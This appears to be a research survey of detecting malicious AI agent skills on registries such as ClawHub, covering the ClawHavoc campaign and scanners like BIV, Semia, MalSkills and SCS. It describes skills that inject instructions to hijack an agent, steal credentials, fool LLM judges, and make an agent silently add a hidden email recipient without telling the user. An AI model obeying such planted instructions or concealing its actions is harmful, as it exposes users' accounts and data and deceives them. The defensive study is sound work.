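# Detecting malicious AI agent skills by meaning, behaviour and provenance

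## Agent skills, open registries and the detection problem

An agent skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an AI agent loads for a particular kind of task. An agent is a large language model connected to tools, so it can run commands, edit files and call online services as well as write text. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced the skill format in 2025 and made it an open standard that December. Dozens of coding agents and personal assistants now support it. Anyone can write a skill, and anyone else can install it from public catalogues called registries. Early in 2026, attackers began to publish skills designed to steal from the people who installed them. Researchers look for a malicious skill by analysing what its contents mean, running it and watching what happens, or tracing where it came from.

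### What a skill contains and how an agent loads it

Agent Skills' *Specification* defines a skill as a folder with one required file, SKILL.md. The file opens with a short block of fields, of which only a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024 are required. An experimental field lists pre-approved tools. The instructions follow the block in ordinary prose, with no restriction on their form. The folder may also contain scripts, reference documents, templates, images or any other file.

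Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes how an agent loads a skill in stages. At startup, the agent copies the name and description of every installed skill into its system prompt, the standing text that the model receives before any request. When a request seems to match a description, the agent loads the whole of SKILL.md into its context window, the text it is currently working from. It then opens any files mentioned in SKILL.md that look useful. Anthropic's example is a skill for PDF documents that keeps its form-filling instructions in a separate file, which the agent opens only when there is a form to fill. The same skill includes a Python script that extracts form fields, and the agent can run the script without loading its code into context. This saves space, but it also means the agent may run suspicious code that the model would have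 rejected if the code had been loaded.

*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, defines a skill as a tuple S = (C, π, T, R). C is the condition under which the skill applies, π is the policy that chooses the agent's next action based on what it has observed and done so far, T is the condition for stopping, and R is the interface through which an agent or another program calls the skill. A skill therefore differs from a web-search tool, which has a fixed interface and makes no decisions of its own, and from a prompt template, which has no conditions for starting or stopping. The important part for detection is π, which may be code, plain English or a mixture. Inspecting a skill therefore means inspecting a program that is written partly in prose and interpreted by a language model.

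People have good reason to install skills that strangers wrote. In SkillsBench, a benchmark cited by Jiang and colleagues, curated skills raised agents' success rate by 16.2 percentage points on average, while skills that agents generated for themselves lowered it by 1.3 points.

A malicious skill is dangerous because of the access the agent already has. OpenClaw, Peter Steinberger's open-source personal agent, runs on the user's machine and can execute shell commands, change files and make network requests. Once the text of SKILL.md is in the context window, the model treats it as guidance for the task, and any resulting commands run under the user's account. Nothing in such a command shows that it came from the skill's author rather than the user. According to *From Automation to Infection* (2026), by the malware-analysis service VirusTotal, the damage can extend to essentially the user's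 entire system unless the user has isolated the agent. It can also extend beyond the machine, since people connect their agents to email, calendars and messaging accounts. Unit 42, the threat research group at Palo Alto Networks, points out that no barrier separates a skill's logic from the agent's authority, so a malicious skill can act through sessions where the agent is already logged in.

Anthropic advised users to install skills only from trusted sources and to audit any others thoroughly before use. Public registries make that advice hard to follow.

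### Registries that host and registries that point

ClawHub, the public registry for OpenClaw, keeps its own copies of the skills it lists. OpenClaw documents that each publication creates a new version. According to OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works*, a listing also records the skill's owner, files, stated source and scan status.

Vercel, the cloud company that operates Skills.sh, calls it "a leaderboard, not a registry" in *Building a self-driving skills.sh leaderboard*. An author puts a skill in a repository on GitHub, the code-hosting site, and the skill appears on Skills.sh once people install it. SkillsDirectory also points to outside repositories, but its operators moderate submissions. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports 18,412 skills on ClawHub, 86,800 on Skills.sh and 36,109 on SkillsDirectory on 9 March 2026.

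An operator that hosts copies of skills can delete a malicious one, but an operator that only links to skills can remove only the link. Vercel hides suspicious skills from its rankings and search results, but anyone with the direct address can still reach them, behind a warning banner. The advice in skills.sh's *Frequently Asked Questions* for users who have a problem with a skill is to open an issue in the skill's own GitHub repository, which is reasonable for a bug but doesn't help against an attacker who controls the repository. Links also go out of date. When Holzbauer and colleagues tried to download the skills that the indexes listed, 21,800 were no longer in the listed repositories.

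In the same crawl, most skills from each of the four sources contained no scripts. The share with at least one script was 44.1% on ClawHub and between 11.8% and 15.7% on Skills.sh, SkillsDirectory and GitHub. A tool that looks only for malicious programs therefore has nothing to examine in most skills.

In early 2026, ClawHub's only restriction on publishers was that they have a GitHub account at least one week old, according to The Hacker News. Steinberger then added a reporting feature that hid a skill by default once more than three users had reported it. *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*, published by The Decoder, covers the automated scanning that followed. The campaign that prompted both measures had already filled a good part of the registry by then.

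### The ClawHavoc campaign

Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc*, a report from the emergency response team of the Chinese security firm Antiy, dates the first malicious skill on ClawHub to 27 January 2026 and the start of mass publication to 31 January. The security company Koi disclosed and named the campaign on 1 February. For Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026), the researcher Oren Yomtov and an OpenClaw agent audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%. They attributed 335 of those to a single campaign. By 16 February Koi had raised the count to 824, but the registry had grown past 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen to just under 8%.

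The attack relied on users running the malware themselves, so it needed no software flaw. A user looking for a YouTube summariser, a cryptocurrency wallet tracker or a Yahoo Finance feed found a skill with long, professional-looking documentation. Under the heading "Prerequisites", the attacker had written that the skill would not work without a helper program. Windows users were told to download the program from GitHub and run it, and Mac users were told to paste a command into the terminal. The Windows download was a trojan that could log keystrokes. The Mac command led, after some intermediate steps, to Atomic Stealer, malware that its makers sell for $500 to $1,000 a month. Atomic Stealer copies saved passwords, browser data, keys to remote servers and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. Antiy CERT found that it also shows a fake dialog asking for the user's system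 password.

When VirusTotal examined one of these skills, no antivirus engine flagged it, because the package contained almost no code. The harmful program was elsewhere, and the skill only gave a reason to download it, so VirusTotal described the workflow itself as the malware.

Most of the campaign came from one ClawHub account, hightower6eu, but counts of its skills vary by source and date. VirusTotal had analysed 314 and judged them all malicious. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) lists 386 skills, 354 of them from this account. Antiy CERT searched ClawHub's historical repository, which included packages since removed from the registry, and attributed 677 of 1,184 to the account. Any count of malicious skills on ClawHub therefore needs a date and a rule for counting deleted ones.

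Each detection method could have found evidence against these malicious skills. A reader of the text would have seen that an everyday utility required an unrelated program from a stranger's account, often stated plainly in the first paragraph of SKILL.md. A sandbox, an isolated and monitored test environment, would have recorded a download from an attacker's server and then a program searching for passwords and wallets, but only if the test run carried out the setup steps, which the attacker had addressed to a human. A check of the publisher would have shown that one account had posted more than 300 skills within about three days, including 28 versions of the same auto-updater under different names.

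ClawHavoc was in this sense an easy case, and a few of the other skills that Koi found were harder to detect. Two of them searched Polymarket, a prediction market, with code that appeared to be genuine. One line among hundreds gave the attacker remote control of the machine whenever the user ran a search. The skills had no odd prerequisite for a reader to notice, and a test that installed them without running a search would have recorded nothing. The publisher's identity can also mislead, by casting suspicion on a harmless skill. OpenSourceMalware's total of 386 counts skills by author, and it includes a Tesla skill that the same page describes as currently not malicious, because its author had also published a harmful one.

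### Malicious, vulnerable and merely powerful

That Tesla skill raises the question of what a detector should find. VirusTotal divided the dangerous skills in its first batch of about 3,000 into two groups. Many came from careless authors, who had left passwords in the code, run commands unsafely or requested more permissions than the job needed. The others were malicious from the start. A vulnerable skill can cause as much damage as a malicious one if somebody exploits it, but its author meant no harm and may be the first victim. Holzbauer and colleagues found 12 working credentials in published skills, including keys to paid AI services, which an attacker could have used at the owners' expense.

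Other skills are powerful without being malicious or flawed. A skill that deploys a website, for example, must read cloud credentials and run commands on a server. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), a study by staff of the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, argues that trust in a skill depends on how its declared purpose, the authority it requests and the setting in which the agent works fit together, and is not a property of its code. A high-risk skill can be legitimate if its author has documented it properly and its users deploy it in a suitable place. Even with clean files, a skill can be unsafe because it claims more authority than its purpose warrants.

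Code alone does not always show whether a skill is malicious. Koi found a skill called rankaj that presented itself as a weather tool. According to Antiy CERT, it was built to fetch real forecasts from a public weather service and email them to the user. It also read the file where OpenClaw keeps the keys to paid AI services and sent the contents to an outside address. An honest skill that tells users how much they have spent with their AI provider would also read that file and send a key over the network, perhaps through the same two functions. But it would send the key to the company that issued it, for a purpose the user requested, whereas the weather skill has no use for the key. A rule that flags or permits skills based only on whether they read credentials and contact a server would treat both skills the same way.

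Vercel built its automated reviewer, a language model, around this difficulty. The reviewer looks for skills that a user could not read and understand, such as those with obfuscated code or a bare instruction to run something from a web address. It does not treat calls to outside services or the reading of environment variables (settings where programs commonly keep their keys) as suspicious in themselves. Vercel even calls skills "prompt injections by design", meaning that text from a third party is supposed to steer the model. Checking for readability would have worked well against ClawHavoc, but it is less obviously the right test for rankaj, whose code was plain to anyone who opened it. The evidence against rankaj is the mismatch between a weather forecast and a set of AI keys, which a reviewer can notice only with some idea of what weather forecasts require.

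### Three approaches and four measures

Semantic analysis examines the meaning of a skill's text and code without running it. This is often done by a large language model, as in VirusTotal's Code Insight, which uses one of Google's Gemini models to summarise what a skill would do. Behavioural analysis examines what an agent does when it runs the skill, either in a sandbox or in ordinary use. Provenance analysis examines a skill's origin instead of its content, including who published it, which repository it came from, its version history, how many copies exist and whether anyone has signed it.

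The approaches cover different parts of the problem. Koc and colleagues divide the risk into an artifact layer (the files themselves), a tool layer (the outside systems the skill is written to use) and a runtime layer (what the agent actually does). Semantic analysis covers the files and can support some inferences about the tools. Only behavioural analysis covers the runtime layer. Provenance falls outside these layers because it concerns the people and accounts the files came from.

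A scanner, meaning any automated tool that gives skills a security verdict, can miss malicious skills or flag harmless ones, and four quantities describe how often. Prevalence is the share of skills in a registry that are malicious. The true positive rate is the share of malicious skills that the scanner flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless skills that it flags, where "harmless" means any skill not built to do harm, including careless and powerful ones. Precision is the share of flagged skills that are malicious.

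Suppose a registry holds 10,000 skills, of which 100 are malicious, a prevalence of 1%. A scanner has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%.

| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The scanner sounds accurate, yet precision is 90 out of 585, or about 15%. More than five of every six flags fall on harmless skills. In general,

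precision = (true positive rate × prevalence) / (true positive rate × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)).

If 10% of skills were malicious, the same scanner would flag 900 malicious skills and 450 harmless ones, and its precision would rise to two thirds. At 1% prevalence, cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 1% would raise precision to just under half (90 out of 189), even though the scanner would catch no more malicious skills. When malicious skills are rare, whether anyone can act on the flags depends largely on the false positive rate. A precision figure from one collection of skills does not carry over to a registry with a different prevalence.

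These calculations assume that we already know which skills are malicious, but for real registries that knowledge is patchy. Holzbauer and colleagues treat scanner results as alerts, not labels, because they know of no reliable collection of confirmed cases to check them against. Koc and colleagues released verdicts on 67,453 ClawHub skills and call them a "silver standard" because they came from an automated review run almost entirely by a language model. A true positive rate calculated against such labels partly measures how often the detector agrees with the automated reviewer.

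## The case for reading what a skill means

Anyone who opened rankaj's files before installing it could have seen that this weather tool read a list of AI keys. Supporters of semantic analysis argue that many malicious skills contain similarly visible evidence.

Much of that evidence is in the prose. In *"Do not mention this to the user"* (2026), Yi Liu, Zhihao Chen and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, and 84.2% of the vulnerabilities they labelled in those skills were in SKILL.md. This suggests that a tool that examines only code would miss most of these vulnerabilities. The figure isn't the share of malicious skills that a reader of SKILL.md would catch, because one skill can carry several labels. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026) describes a real skill presented as a messaging integration. Its metadata takes control of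 the agent as effectively as code would, by telling it in ordinary language to use the skill for every question the user asks and to pass each exchange through a background script.

A registry can also read every file in a skill before anyone installs it. Defences that watch a running agent catch an attack only once it has begun, as Wen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Semia*.

A test run reveals only what the skill did during that run, and some skills have a dormant trigger, a condition that must hold before the harmful behaviour appears. The Polymarket skills that Koi found did nothing wrong until the user ran a search. Someone reading the skill doesn't have to guess the condition, because the harmful branch is in the file whether or not it ever runs. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that some malware also behaves well when it detects a test environment, but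 a skill's text stays the same during testing.

### Pattern rules and single judges

The simplest scanner searches every file in a skill for a list of suspicious patterns, such as a function that runs shell commands or a known malicious address, and reports the matching lines. It is fast, gives the same answer every time and is easy to audit, but it finds only the patterns someone thought to list. It can miss the same act written as an English instruction or as a call to an unlisted library.

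Wang and colleagues ran several public scanners on 200 ClawHub skills, half of them malicious. Nova-Proximity, which relies mainly on patterns, caught 4 of the 100 malicious skills and flagged 25 of the harmless ones. Skill-Security-Scan caught 40 malicious skills but flagged 50 harmless ones, so its flags were less accurate than flagging skills at random. In *From Instructions to Exploits*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested another rule-based tool, SkillFortify, on 234 skills. It did better, catching 91.5% of the malicious ones, but only 57.2% of the skills it flagged were malicious, compared with half of the whole set.

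An LLM judge is a large language model that receives a skill's text and code and decides whether the skill is malicious. It can interpret instructions that match no predefined pattern. Wu and colleagues tested this with one call to Claude Opus 4.6 per skill, on 404 malicious and 502 harmless skills. The judge flagged only 3 of the harmless skills but missed about three in ten of the malicious ones. It caught only 14 of the 44 malicious skills that came from real registries.

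A model used as a judge may also give different verdicts on the same skill. Wen and colleagues twice gave a model a skill called clawnads, which operates a cryptocurrency wallet. The skill's text requires an operator's approval for payments to outside wallets but lets payments between agents go through immediately, so a message from a stranger's agent might be enough to move money. The model flagged the missing approval on the first run, with medium confidence, but on the second it described the arrangement as intentional and adequately protected. A registry could not tell which answer to act on.

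The more complex methods still use a language model, but they either give it a narrower task or add checks that don't depend on its output.

### Comparing what a skill declares with what it does

Wu and colleagues at Palo Alto Networks built behavioral integrity verification (BIV). Despite its name, BIV checks a skill without running it. It describes the skill's metadata, code and instructions with one vocabulary of 29 capabilities. The vocabulary covers network access, files, running programs, environment settings, encoding, credentials and instructions meant to take over the agent.

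For a skill s, D(s) is the set of capabilities that the metadata declares and A(s) is the set that the code and instructions actually use. BIV then calculates two differences:

- U(s) = A(s) \ D(s), the capabilities that the skill uses but never declared.
- O(s) = D(s) \ A(s), the capabilities that it declared but never uses.

If rankaj's metadata mentioned only fetching forecasts, D would include outbound web access, while A would also include reading and transmitting credentials. U would then consist of those two credential capabilities. If an honest author had documented both, U would be empty.

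BIV fills one set by parsing the structured fields and having a language model read the descriptions. For the other set, code analysers look for capabilities in the scripts while a language model reads the instructions. For Python, the analyser follows data from a source, such as a credential file, through any encoding to a destination, such as a network request. For JavaScript and shell scripts, it only checks whether a source and a destination appear in the same file. The language model must quote the skill for each capability it reports, and BIV discards the report if the quotation isn't in the skill. This check removed 5.7% of the model's reports.

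BIV passes the resulting evidence, along with the skill itself, to an LLM judge. It also has an override. Writing V for a rule that equals 1 when the structural evidence reaches a high risk level, the verdict is

malicious = (V = 1) or (the judge answers "malicious").

The judge can therefore add a flag but can't remove one. Wu and colleagues describe a presentation-editing skill whose 38 KB script contained one encoded line that gave an outsider remote control of the machine. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both classified the skill as safe, and Sonnet's output described the encoding and code evaluation as necessary for the skill's work. The override flagged the skill because its code decoded hidden content and then ran it.

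On the 906 skills, BIV reached an F1 of 0.949 with Opus as its judge and 0.946 with Sonnet. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is the true positive rate, so it is high only if both are high. The single Opus judge scored 0.81 on the same skills, so the extra evidence and the override raised F1 by about 0.14.

Most of the malicious skills behind that headline figure were artificial. Wu and colleagues generated 360 of the 404 themselves, using two published attack methods. The other 44 were real attacks, taken from the 157 that Liu and colleagues had confirmed. Only 44 remained because most of the original repositories had disappeared, and Wu and colleagues removed another 12 skills after neither running them nor reading their files showed any malice. On the part of the test that contained the real attacks, BIV's F1 was 0.68. It caught 28 of the 44 with Opus and 38 with Sonnet,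 though the sample is too small to rank the two models.

### Turning prose into facts

Semia, the analyser by Wen and colleagues, uses a language model to translate a skill but not to reach the verdict. The translation is a list of short facts about the skill: the calls it makes, the data passed between them, the approvals it requires and the promises in its documentation. The facts are written in Datalog, a logic language in which a program checks whether some combination of facts holds.

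A model's first translation often leaves something out, so Semia repeats the step up to five times. A checker first rejects any translation that is broken, for instance one in which a call uses a value that nothing produced. Semia then turns the facts back into English and measures how much of the original they cover. The distance is

d = 1 − (units of the source that the translation covers / all units of the source),

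where a unit is a paragraph, list or configuration field. Once the distance falls below a set threshold, Semia accepts the facts and runs eleven fixed queries over them. Each finding includes the path that triggered it, which a reviewer can read.

The weather tool and the honest spending tracker from the introduction show how the queries work. Both read an API key from a file and send it over the web, so they share these facts:

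```
skill(s).                action(a, s).
call(c1, a, fs_read).    call_target_sensitive(c1).
call(c2, a, net_write).  call_next(c1, c2).
secret(key).             secret_var(v, key).
call_output(c1, contents, v).
call_input(c2, body, v).
```

In words, skill s has an action a that first reads a file known to hold credentials (c1) and then sends data over the network (c2). The variable v carries the key from one call to the other. Semia's query for leaks, with its conditions reordered and a comment beside each, is:

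```
leak(s, a, c) :-
    call_input(c, _, v), var_secret(v),  // the call receives a secret
    call(c, a, E), action(a, s),         // the call belongs to this skill
    (E = net_write ; E = net_read),      // it uses the network
    !barrier_gate(a, allowlist),         // no allowlist restricts it
    !barrier_gate(a, human_approval),    // nobody has to approve it
    !call_target_trusted(c).             // nothing marks its destination as trusted
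```

The exclamation mark means that no such fact exists, so a missing fact counts against the skill. With only the facts that the two skills share, the query flags both the honest skill and the malicious one.

Two other queries fire as well. The overreach query looks for a secret in an action that has no permission to use it. The shadow-credentials query looks for a skill that reads a credential file and also contacts an untrusted address, even if no data visibly passes between the two, because the agent could carry the data across itself. A fourth query, for contradictions, needs a promise in the documentation before it can fire. Adding facts changes the outcome:

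| Facts added to the shared ones | Leak | Overreach | Shadow credentials | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fires | Fires | Fires | No |
| The action may use this key | Fires | No | Fires | No |
| The destination is trusted | No | Fires | No | No |
| Both of these | No | No | No | No |
| The documentation promises "read-only" | Fires | Fires | Fires | Fires |

The spending tracker counts as clean only if the translation records both that its task requires the key and that the key goes to a trusted destination, in this case the company that issued it. Neither is true of the weather tool. If its author had also promised that it was read-only, that false promise would be further evidence against it. Semia found a similar contradiction in a shell-safety skill that was documented as not executing commands but came with scripts that changed files during installation.

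A call's destination matters a great deal here, and BIV doesn't record it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't distinguish a call to a skill's own service from a call to any other host. BIV can separate the honest skill from the thief's only if the honest author declared the use of the key and the thief did not, or if the LLM judge detects the difference. Semia can use the destination directly, but only if the language model correctly identified its owner.

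Wen and colleagues tested Semia on 541 skills. Two of the team had labelled 301 of these risky and 240 clean. Semia found 97.7% of the risky skills with a precision of 84.5%, for an F1 of 90.6%. When the same language model was asked directly for a verdict, its F1 was 70.7%. Translating each skill once and running the queries raised the F1 to 86.6%, and repeating the translation added the last four points. Most of the improvement therefore came from separating translation from judgement.

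### Following an attack across files

A skill can spread a theft across files that each look ordinary. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a tool for diagnosing remote-access problems. SKILL.md contains an instruction for the agent to prepare a bundle of diagnostic files, a configuration file adds the user's cloud credentials to the bundle, and a script uploads it. Legitimate support tools also collect and upload files, so the theft becomes clear only when a reader follows the credentials from the configuration file to the upload.

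Their system, MalSkills, works in three stages. It first extracts sensitive operations, such as reading a file or contacting a server, using 2,665 code patterns and a language model to find those described in prose. It then builds a graph that links each operation to its file, to the objects it acts on and to any data that moves between operations. Finally, it searches the graph for known kinds of attack using fixed patterns, and a language model examines the connected evidence for anything the patterns miss or get wrong. Wang and colleagues call this approach neuro-symbolic because it combines a neural network with explicit rules.

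The test used the 200 ClawHub skills already mentioned. For the malicious half, the researchers recovered 597 reported skills from the registry's archive and removed duplicates, leaving 100. MalSkills detected 92 of these and flagged 5 of the 100 harmless skills, for an F1 of 0.93.

With the code patterns removed from its first stage, MalSkills caught only 27 malicious skills. With the language model removed from its last stage, it flagged 49 harmless skills instead of 5. Removing the fixed attack patterns from the last stage changed nothing on this test. MalSkills thus relies on rules to collect evidence and on a language model to decide what it means, which is nearly the reverse of Semia.

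The malicious skills that MalSkills missed are a problem for the case for reading skills on the grounds that malice sits in prose. Some used their documentation to deceive users or direct them to an outside download, as the ClawHavoc skills did. MalSkills looks for sensitive operations, and a persuasive paragraph may not contain one.

Zhao and colleagues go further and treat the prose as part of the program. Their Supply-Chain Scanner for Agent Skills, or SCS, divides SKILL.md into steps and has a language model translate each relevant step into statements that resemble Python. The model may use only a short list of operations, such as reading a file, running a script or sending a web request. An instruction to read a file of keys and upload it becomes:

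```
v0 = read_file("keys.txt")
http_post("<address>", v0)
```

A parser rejects unknown operations, malformed arguments and undefined variables, and returns the errors to the model for correction. SCS keeps a table of results so that "the file" in one step can refer to a result from an earlier step. It then joins the translated prose and the skill's real code into a single dependency graph.

Each variable v in the graph has a state

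σ(v) = ⟨T, S, C⟩.

T records how far the source is from trustworthy, on four levels, and S records how sensitive the data is, on five levels from public to secret. C is the set of security-relevant operations that produced the value. When two values combine, SCS takes the worse of the two trust levels, the higher sensitivity and every operation from both:

σ₁ ⊔ σ₂ = ⟨max(T₁, T₂), max(S₁, S₂), C₁ ∪ C₂⟩.

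It repeats this through the graph until no state changes, then applies fixed rules. One rule reports possible data theft if a network operation sends data from a variable at or above the fourth sensitivity level. In the example, v0 gets a high sensitivity from the file, and the second statement triggers the rule.

Zhao and colleagues apply this to another presentation skill. Its instructions require the agent to run a "backup" script on the finished file, and the script sends the file to an outside server. The instruction looks routine by itself, and so does a script that uploads whatever file it receives. SCS connected the two and identified the skill as malicious with all five language models tested. Five of the seven rival tools missed it or gave answers that varied with the model.

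### What the test scores can support

The tests differ in size, labels and how the researchers chose the harmless skills. The false positive rates below for Semia and SCS are calculated from the published counts and rates.

| Method | Skills in the test | What it had to find | True positive rate | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's rule-based component | 906 | Malicious skills | 35% | 18% | 0.44 |
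| Single LLM judge | 906 | Malicious skills | 69% | 0.6% | 0.81 |
| BIV | 906 | Malicious skills | 93% | 2.2% | 0.95 |
| Semia | 541 | Risky skills | 98% | 22.5% | 0.91 |
| MalSkills | 200 | Malicious skills | 92% | 5% | 0.93 |
| SCS, average of five models | 234 | Malicious skills | 95% | 24% | 0.87 |

Only the first three rows can be compared directly, and in those BIV does better than both simpler methods. The other rows don't show which elaborate method is best, because each team tested skills it had selected and ranked its own tool first.

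MalSkills scored much lower in the one retest. Zhao and colleagues ran it with five language models on their 234 skills, and its average F1 was 74.2%, compared with the 93% its developers had reported. Unfamiliar attacks can't fully explain the drop, because many of the malicious skills came from the MalSkills collection. MalSkills still caught most of the malicious skills, but it also flagged about 60% of the harmless ones. Even with the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, its false positive rate was 14% in the developers' test and 74% in the retest. Different harmless skills, or a different way of running the tool, might account for this. Either way, a scanner's score on one small collection is a poor guide to how it will perform on another.

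### Does a risk show intent?

Semia found at least one critical risk in more than half of 13,728 public skills. Koi estimated at the height of ClawHavoc that about 12% of ClawHub was malicious, so most of the skills Semia flagged must have been written without harmful intent. Critics can fairly object that such a tool measures how dangerous a skill could be but doesn't show whether anyone built it to do damage.

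Semia is designed mainly to find safeguards that honest skill authors forgot. Wen and colleagues assume an attacker who plants text in an email or web page that the agent will read, but who can't alter the skill's own files. Only four of the eleven queries check for signs of a malicious author. In the 541-skill test, 278 of the 301 risky skills lacked a human approval step, while obfuscated code, dormant payloads, hard-coded control servers and contradicted promises together accounted for 12 of 477 labels. Semia found all 12, but that is too few cases to show how well it would perform against determined attackers. Its true positive rate of 97.7% mostly measures how well it finds missing approvals.

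Reviewers confirmed 17 serious vulnerabilities among the skills that Semia flagged, and OpenClaw's maintainers accepted all of them. A registry could still use such findings to ask skill authors for fixes. But if it treated every flag as malice, it would constantly and wrongly ban these authors as criminals.

Wu and colleagues try to separate oversight from adversarial intent. They ran BIV on 49,943 skills from OpenClaw's registry and found 250,706 differences between declared and actual capabilities, with at least one in 80.0% of skills. They then sorted 163,754 of these differences by probable cause. Fifteen rules dealt with the clear cases. A language model sorted the rest, considering all of a skill's differences together so that it could recognise a sequence such as stealing a file and then sending it. They attributed 81.1% of the sorted differences to oversight and 18.9% to adversarial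 intent. Documentation errors alone made up 38.2%.

The split is a sensible answer to the objection, since it reflects the fact that an undeclared capability usually means poor documentation. But the rules BIV uses to make the split bring back some of the original problem. One of the fifteen rules assigns the label "credential theft" when a skill combines credential access with outbound network traffic. The honest spending tracker does this, and if its author had forgotten to declare it, the rule could count the omission as theft. Another rule treats any instruction-level capability as an attempt to hijack the agent. Wu and colleagues later report that 96% of the differences in that category were adversarial, but the rule itself must have largely produced that figure.

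No one checked the intent labels against human judgement either. Two annotators reviewed 150 differences, and where both could decide, they agreed with BIV's evidence in roughly 88% to 98% of cases. They assessed only whether the skill had the capability, not why. Nearly 5% of the classified differences were ambiguous, and the headline split counts those as oversight.

Another scan gives reason to doubt BIV's classifications. BIV classified 4,397 skills, or 8.8% of the registry, as malicious. Zhao and colleagues scanned 66,157 ClawHub skills from April 2026 and confirmed 627 as malicious, just under 1%. Their figure is a minimum because they reviewed only the skills SCS had flagged, and the two snapshots differ. Even so, the ninefold gap is hard to explain unless many of the skills BIV classified as malicious were written by careless developers, not attackers.

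In the scans that produced confirmed cases, people decided which of the risky skills were malicious. MalSkills flagged 620 of 150,108 skills from seven registries, and Wang and colleagues read all 620 and confirmed 400. Many of the rest were harmless skills that installed software from the internet or used credentials with a remote service. SCS flagged 2,473 candidates, and Zhao and colleagues confirmed 627 through test runs and manual review. Two publishers accounted for 88% of those 627, so there were far fewer separate attackers than skills. On this evidence, a semantic scanner is good at reducing a registry to a list that people can review, but much less reliable for making the final decision about whether an author meant harm.

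### When the attacker writes the evidence

A semantic scanner reads text that an attacker may have written. Wang and colleagues warn that instructions embedded in a skill, or even an innocent-sounding description, can mislead an LLM-based detector. A model can also supply the innocent explanation itself, as happened when two Claude models classified the presentation skill as safe.

Developers respond by giving the model less to decide. Semia and SCS use it mainly as a translator and leave nearly all the judging to fixed rules. BIV requires quotations and has an override that the judge can't cancel. MalSkills asks the model for specific evidence before asking what the evidence means. These measures make it harder for a reassuring description to change a verdict. Semia's test also showed a large improvement over a direct judge, which suggests that splitting the work this way helps even without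 an attacker.

Detectors that read a skill's meaning can still miss facts that the model fails to extract. BIV's quotation check removes claims that the model invented, but doesn't catch capabilities it overlooked. Semia's coverage score is meant to catch omissions, yet Wen and colleagues list adversarial prose among the causes of its remaining misses. In SCS, between 92.5% and 94.5% of 400 sampled instructions were translated correctly, depending on the model. At 94% accuracy, a skill with 20 instructions would have about a 29% chance of a flawless translation if errors were independent. Many errors would be harmless, but Zhao and colleagues drew the sample at random from ClawHub, so it mostly measures how well the models translate instructions whose authors weren't trying to confuse them. Wu and colleagues leave testing BIV against attackers who know its source code to future work.

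## The case for running a skill and watching it

An attacker can describe a theft as a backup, a diagnostic report or a licence check, and a scanner that reads the description may accept it. Supporters of behavioural analysis start from the fact that stealing a password still requires a program to open the file that holds it and send the contents elsewhere. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that attackers can change the wording and packaging of an attack, but the attack must still have observable effects to achieve anything.

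A record of a skill's effects is useful because the agent may not report everything it does. Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 skills as malicious, including an email skill whose instructions have the agent add the attacker's address as a hidden recipient without asking the user or mentioning it in conversation. A log of the outgoing message would include the extra recipient even though the agent's account of its work would leave it out.

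A test run can also check whether a skill does what its documentation promises. The documentation of a skill called oura-briefing promises to delete temporary files only after the user confirms. Skill Vetter, an LLM judge, accepted this and classified the skill as normal. For *SkillSentry* (2026), Li, Ying and colleagues put decoy files in the folder and ran the skill without confirming anything, and the files disappeared. When they ran the same task without the skill, the files stayed. A careful reader could also have found the fault, because the script contains no confirmation step. The run proves that the skill deletes files without confirmation, but not whether its author intended this or forgot the check.

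### From container to verdict

Liu and colleagues ran each skill in its own Docker container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs. Each container had Linux, the common scripting languages, 2 GB of memory and a 60-second limit on execution. It held no real accounts, only decoy credentials planted by the researchers, including fake API keys and fake keys to remote servers. A decoy in outgoing traffic is strong evidence of theft, unless it is going to the service that issues such keys.

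Separate recorders captured network traffic, file changes and system calls. A system call is a program's request to the operating system, for example to open a file, start another program or connect to a server. Programs can't do these things without system calls, so the log doesn't depend on what the agent reports.

A skill normally does nothing until a user asks for something, so the researchers also had to simulate user requests. They started each skill through its documented entry points and had GPT-5.2 write three requests based on the skill's name, description and entry points. One request was typical, one was unusual and one was adversarial. Each skill ran three to five times with different inputs.

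Four kinds of event sent a skill to human reviewers:

- A decoy credential left the container.
- The skill contacted an undocumented address or sent unexpected data.
- Encoded content unpacked into hidden functions.
- A program unexpectedly tried to gain administrator rights.

### What the 98,380-skill study found

Liu and colleagues collected their skills in January 2026 from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two registries that index GitHub repositories. Before running any, they narrowed the collection to 4,287 candidates, using a static search for 14 suspicious patterns and a language model that read the instructions.

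| Stage | Skills | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | 98,380 | |
| Matched a suspicious pattern | 4,287 | 4.4% |
| Triggered a runtime indicator | 762 | 17.8% |
| Confirmed as malicious by two reviewers | 157 | 20.6% |

The reviewers studied the logs, inspected the code and compared each skill's documentation with its behaviour. Each gave a verdict and rated their confidence from 1 to 3. A skill counted as malicious only if both reviewers judged it malicious with a confidence of at least 2. They disagreed on nine skills and settled those with further evidence, such as captured traffic.

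Most of the 605 skills that triggered an indicator but were not confirmed as attacks in this review were legitimate tools, such as credential managers and programs for testing network security. About four in five sandbox alarms did not lead to a confirmed attack. The log could show that a program had read a credential or contacted a server, but someone still had to decide whether the user would have agreed to it.

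By comparing behaviour with documentation, the reviewers found functions in 115 of the 157 malicious skills that nobody could have inferred from the public description. Of these hidden functions, 47.2% were undocumented network addresses, which a traffic log is well suited to finding.

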